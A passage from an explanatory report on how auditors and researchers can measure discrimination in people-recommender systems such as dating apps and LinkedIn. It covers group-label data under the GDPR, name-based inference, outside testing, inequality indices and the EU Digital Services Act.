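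A large platform has the opposite problem, since even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. The auditor has to decide what size of gap matters. American employment guidelines use a four-fifths ratio as a rule of thumb, but Weerts notes that it has no legal force in the Netherlands and can't prove or disprove discrimination even in the United States. The way an auditor describes a gap can also influence the decision. If one group has a 25% chance of selection and another has a 30% chance, the auditor can report the gap as five percentage points or say that the second group's chance is 20% higher.

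### Finding out who belongs to which group

The dating app Breeze had no data on its users' ethnicity, the most basic requirement for an audit. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle prohibits companies from processing data that reveal ethnic origin. The EU's AI Act allows such processing to correct bias, under strict conditions, but only in systems that the Act classes as high-risk. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius found in 2025 that dating apps weren't in that class. In January 2026, Weerts reported that the Netherlands had no general exception to this ban for discrimination tests either.

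A company can ask members to volunteer the information, since the GDPR permits processing with explicit consent. But the members who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose Breeze shows light-skinned members 100 times a month on average. It shows half of its dark-skinned members 100 times and the other half 60 times, so the true gap is 20%. If the less visible half are frustrated and answer three times as often as the rest, the measured gap would be 30%. If they have lost interest in the app and answer a third as often, it would be 10%.

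Breeze could partly check for this without ethnicity data by comparing the average exposure of members who answered with that of members who didn't. But similar averages wouldn't rule out the problem, because light-skinned members are a much larger group and errors among dark-skinned members might have little effect on the averages.

Under strict conditions, public bodies in the Netherlands may also be able to work with the national statistics office, which holds data on migration background. Auditors used such data to examine how the Dutch student finance agency chose students for fraud checks. These records don't include religion or sexual orientation. Some organisations use postcodes as a substitute for migration background, but a postcode describes a neighbourhood, so this can easily misclassify the people who live there.

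Researchers without access to personal records often infer gender and ethnicity from names. For their tests of chatbots, Espín-Noboa and Méndez used software with an average F1 score of 0.95 for gender and 0.84 for ethnicity. F1 combines the share of a group's members that the software identifies with the share of its labels for that group that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

Even random errors in group labels can make unfairness look smaller than it is. Suppose an app shows each of its 100 minority members 50 times a month and each of its 900 majority members 100 times. The software correctly identifies 84 of the minority members, labels the other 16 as majority, and labels 16 majority members as minority. Its F1 score for the minority is then 0.84. The people it labels as minority are shown 58 times on average and the others about 99 times, so a true gap of 50% looks like 41%.

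However, errors may not be random, and an average score can hide much worse results for some groups. Names also indicate how others might see a person, not how the person identifies. Espín-Noboa and Méndez argue that perceived identity is still relevant because people and algorithms often judge others by it. That makes sense for a list of names from a chatbot, but less so for Breeze, where users see photos and a dark-skinned member with a typically Dutch name would end up in the wrong group. Inferring ethnicity from names doesn't avoid the GDPR, since the result is still intended to reveal ethnic origin.

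### Collecting evidence from outside

Outsiders can create test accounts and record whom an app suggests, as researchers did on Twitter. Ten accounts that each received five Breeze profiles a day for 30 days would collect 1,500 suggestions. If a tenth of eligible members were dark-skinned, about 150 of the suggested profiles should be of dark-skinned members, and a count of 105 would be hard to attribute to chance. But an outsider wouldn't know what share of eligible members were dark-skinned, and the accounts' own likes would influence which profiles they received.

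A more controlled test would use pairs of profiles with identical texts and different photos. On the dating app Breeze, this test would show no gap in recommendations at first, because the algorithm has no access to photos. A gap could appear only after real members had liked one profile more than the other, so the researchers would have to deceive members for weeks, on an app where a match leads directly to a paid date. A test of a mentoring site's recommendations would do less harm if no student had to write to an invented mentor.

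Users can also donate records of what they saw to researchers, as participants did in the audit of Twitter timelines described earlier. Donated data have a particular weakness for people recommenders, because each person is shown on other people's screens. If 1% of Breeze's members donated a month of suggestions, someone whom the app had shown 150 times would appear in the data only once or twice. That might be enough to compare large groups, but not to tell whether the app was hiding a particular person. The records would also contain profiles of people who had never agreed to take part.

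Both methods leave out information that the platform already has, because a company can count every appearance of every member.

### Looking for inequality without group labels

LinkedIn avoids needing ethnicity data by first checking whether its experiments make members' results more unequal. It compares the Atkinson index, a measure of inequality, between members who receive a new version of a feature and those who keep the old one. Saint-Jacques and colleagues describe a monthly review in which a team selects the experiments with the largest effects on inequality and meets the people who ran them. If inequality rose, the team recommends looking for the cause, for instance by comparing members by country or network strength.

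LinkedIn applied this method to thousands of experiments over more than a year. Some changes increased inequality without affecting the average, and the company eventually cancelled one attempt to promote a feature that did so. The review often found effects that the teams had not intended.

A change can also reduce inequality among the people in an experiment while increasing it across the whole site. Suppose half of a site's members seldom log in and receive one invitation a month, a quarter receive 16 and a quarter receive 25. The company tests a new recommender on the two active groups, and those who received 16 invitations now receive 25. Among the people in the test, the Atkinson index at ε = 0.5 falls from 0.01 to zero. Across all members, it rises from 0.30 to 0.31 because the inactive half has fallen further behind. LinkedIn therefore also estimates how inequality across the whole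 site would change if everyone in the targeted group received the new version.

However, the index can miss discrimination. If a new recommender took ten invitations a month from every woman and gave them to men who had been receiving ten fewer than those women, the overall distribution of invitations could stay the same, and the index would not change. A company still needs to compare groups to know whether it is treating them equally.

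Outsiders also have to trust the company's account. Saint-Jacques and colleagues' main example concerns job notifications, not suggested contacts. They multiplied its published effects by a random number to protect confidential information, so readers can see that the feature reduced inequality but not by how much.

Breeze could also act without measuring ethnicity. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest reducing popularity bias, which would remove whatever part of the ethnic gap that bias causes. One proposal makes every suggestion mutual, so if the app shows Ana to Ben, it also shows Ben to Ana. If every active member receives five suggestions a day, each also appears in five. Breeze has also let couples choose where to meet instead of sending them to a bar, a simpler change that may help some Muslim members. Without data on ethnicity, though, the company couldn't tell how much any of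 these changes had narrowed the gap.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to let outsiders examine them. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission's first list, in April 2023, included Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Snapchat, TikTok and Twitter, but no dating apps.

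At least once a year, these companies must assess the serious risks their services create, including discrimination and harm to children's rights. They must consider how their recommenders contribute to those risks and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Each company must also pay for a yearly independent audit and publish the results, though it may remove confidential information. The Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

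The Act doesn't prescribe a measure of discrimination or require a separate test for recommendations of people. An auditor could therefore approve a company's risk assessment without counting how often its friend recommender shows members of each ethnic group. The New Mexico judge refused to appoint a monitor partly because the monitor would have had to choose its own standards. European auditors have the same problem to a lesser degree.

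The data access rules may be more useful for studying people recommenders. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request internal data from these platforms to study the risks that the Act covers. The Commission's detailed rules give examples of such data, including users' networks, records of what individual users saw and experiment results. Researchers could use this data to compare how often a friend recommender shows different people, including those it never shows. They would still need a lawful way to find out people's ethnicity.

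Access also depends on companies' cooperation. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Most of the dating and mentoring services discussed here are too small for these rules. Breeze would need about 1,500 times as many users to reach the threshold. Smaller platforms must still explain the main criteria their recommenders use, unless the company has fewer than 50 employees and a low turnover. A university mentoring scheme that admits members individually probably isn't an online platform under the Act, because it doesn't make profiles available to the public. A chatbot must meet the strictest rules only if it counts as an online platform or search engine and the Commission designates it.

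Ordinary discrimination law can still apply to these smaller services, but a case usually begins with a complaint. A mentor whom a site seldom recommends may not know there is anything to complain about, whereas the student in Amsterdam knew that the exam software had trouble detecting her face.
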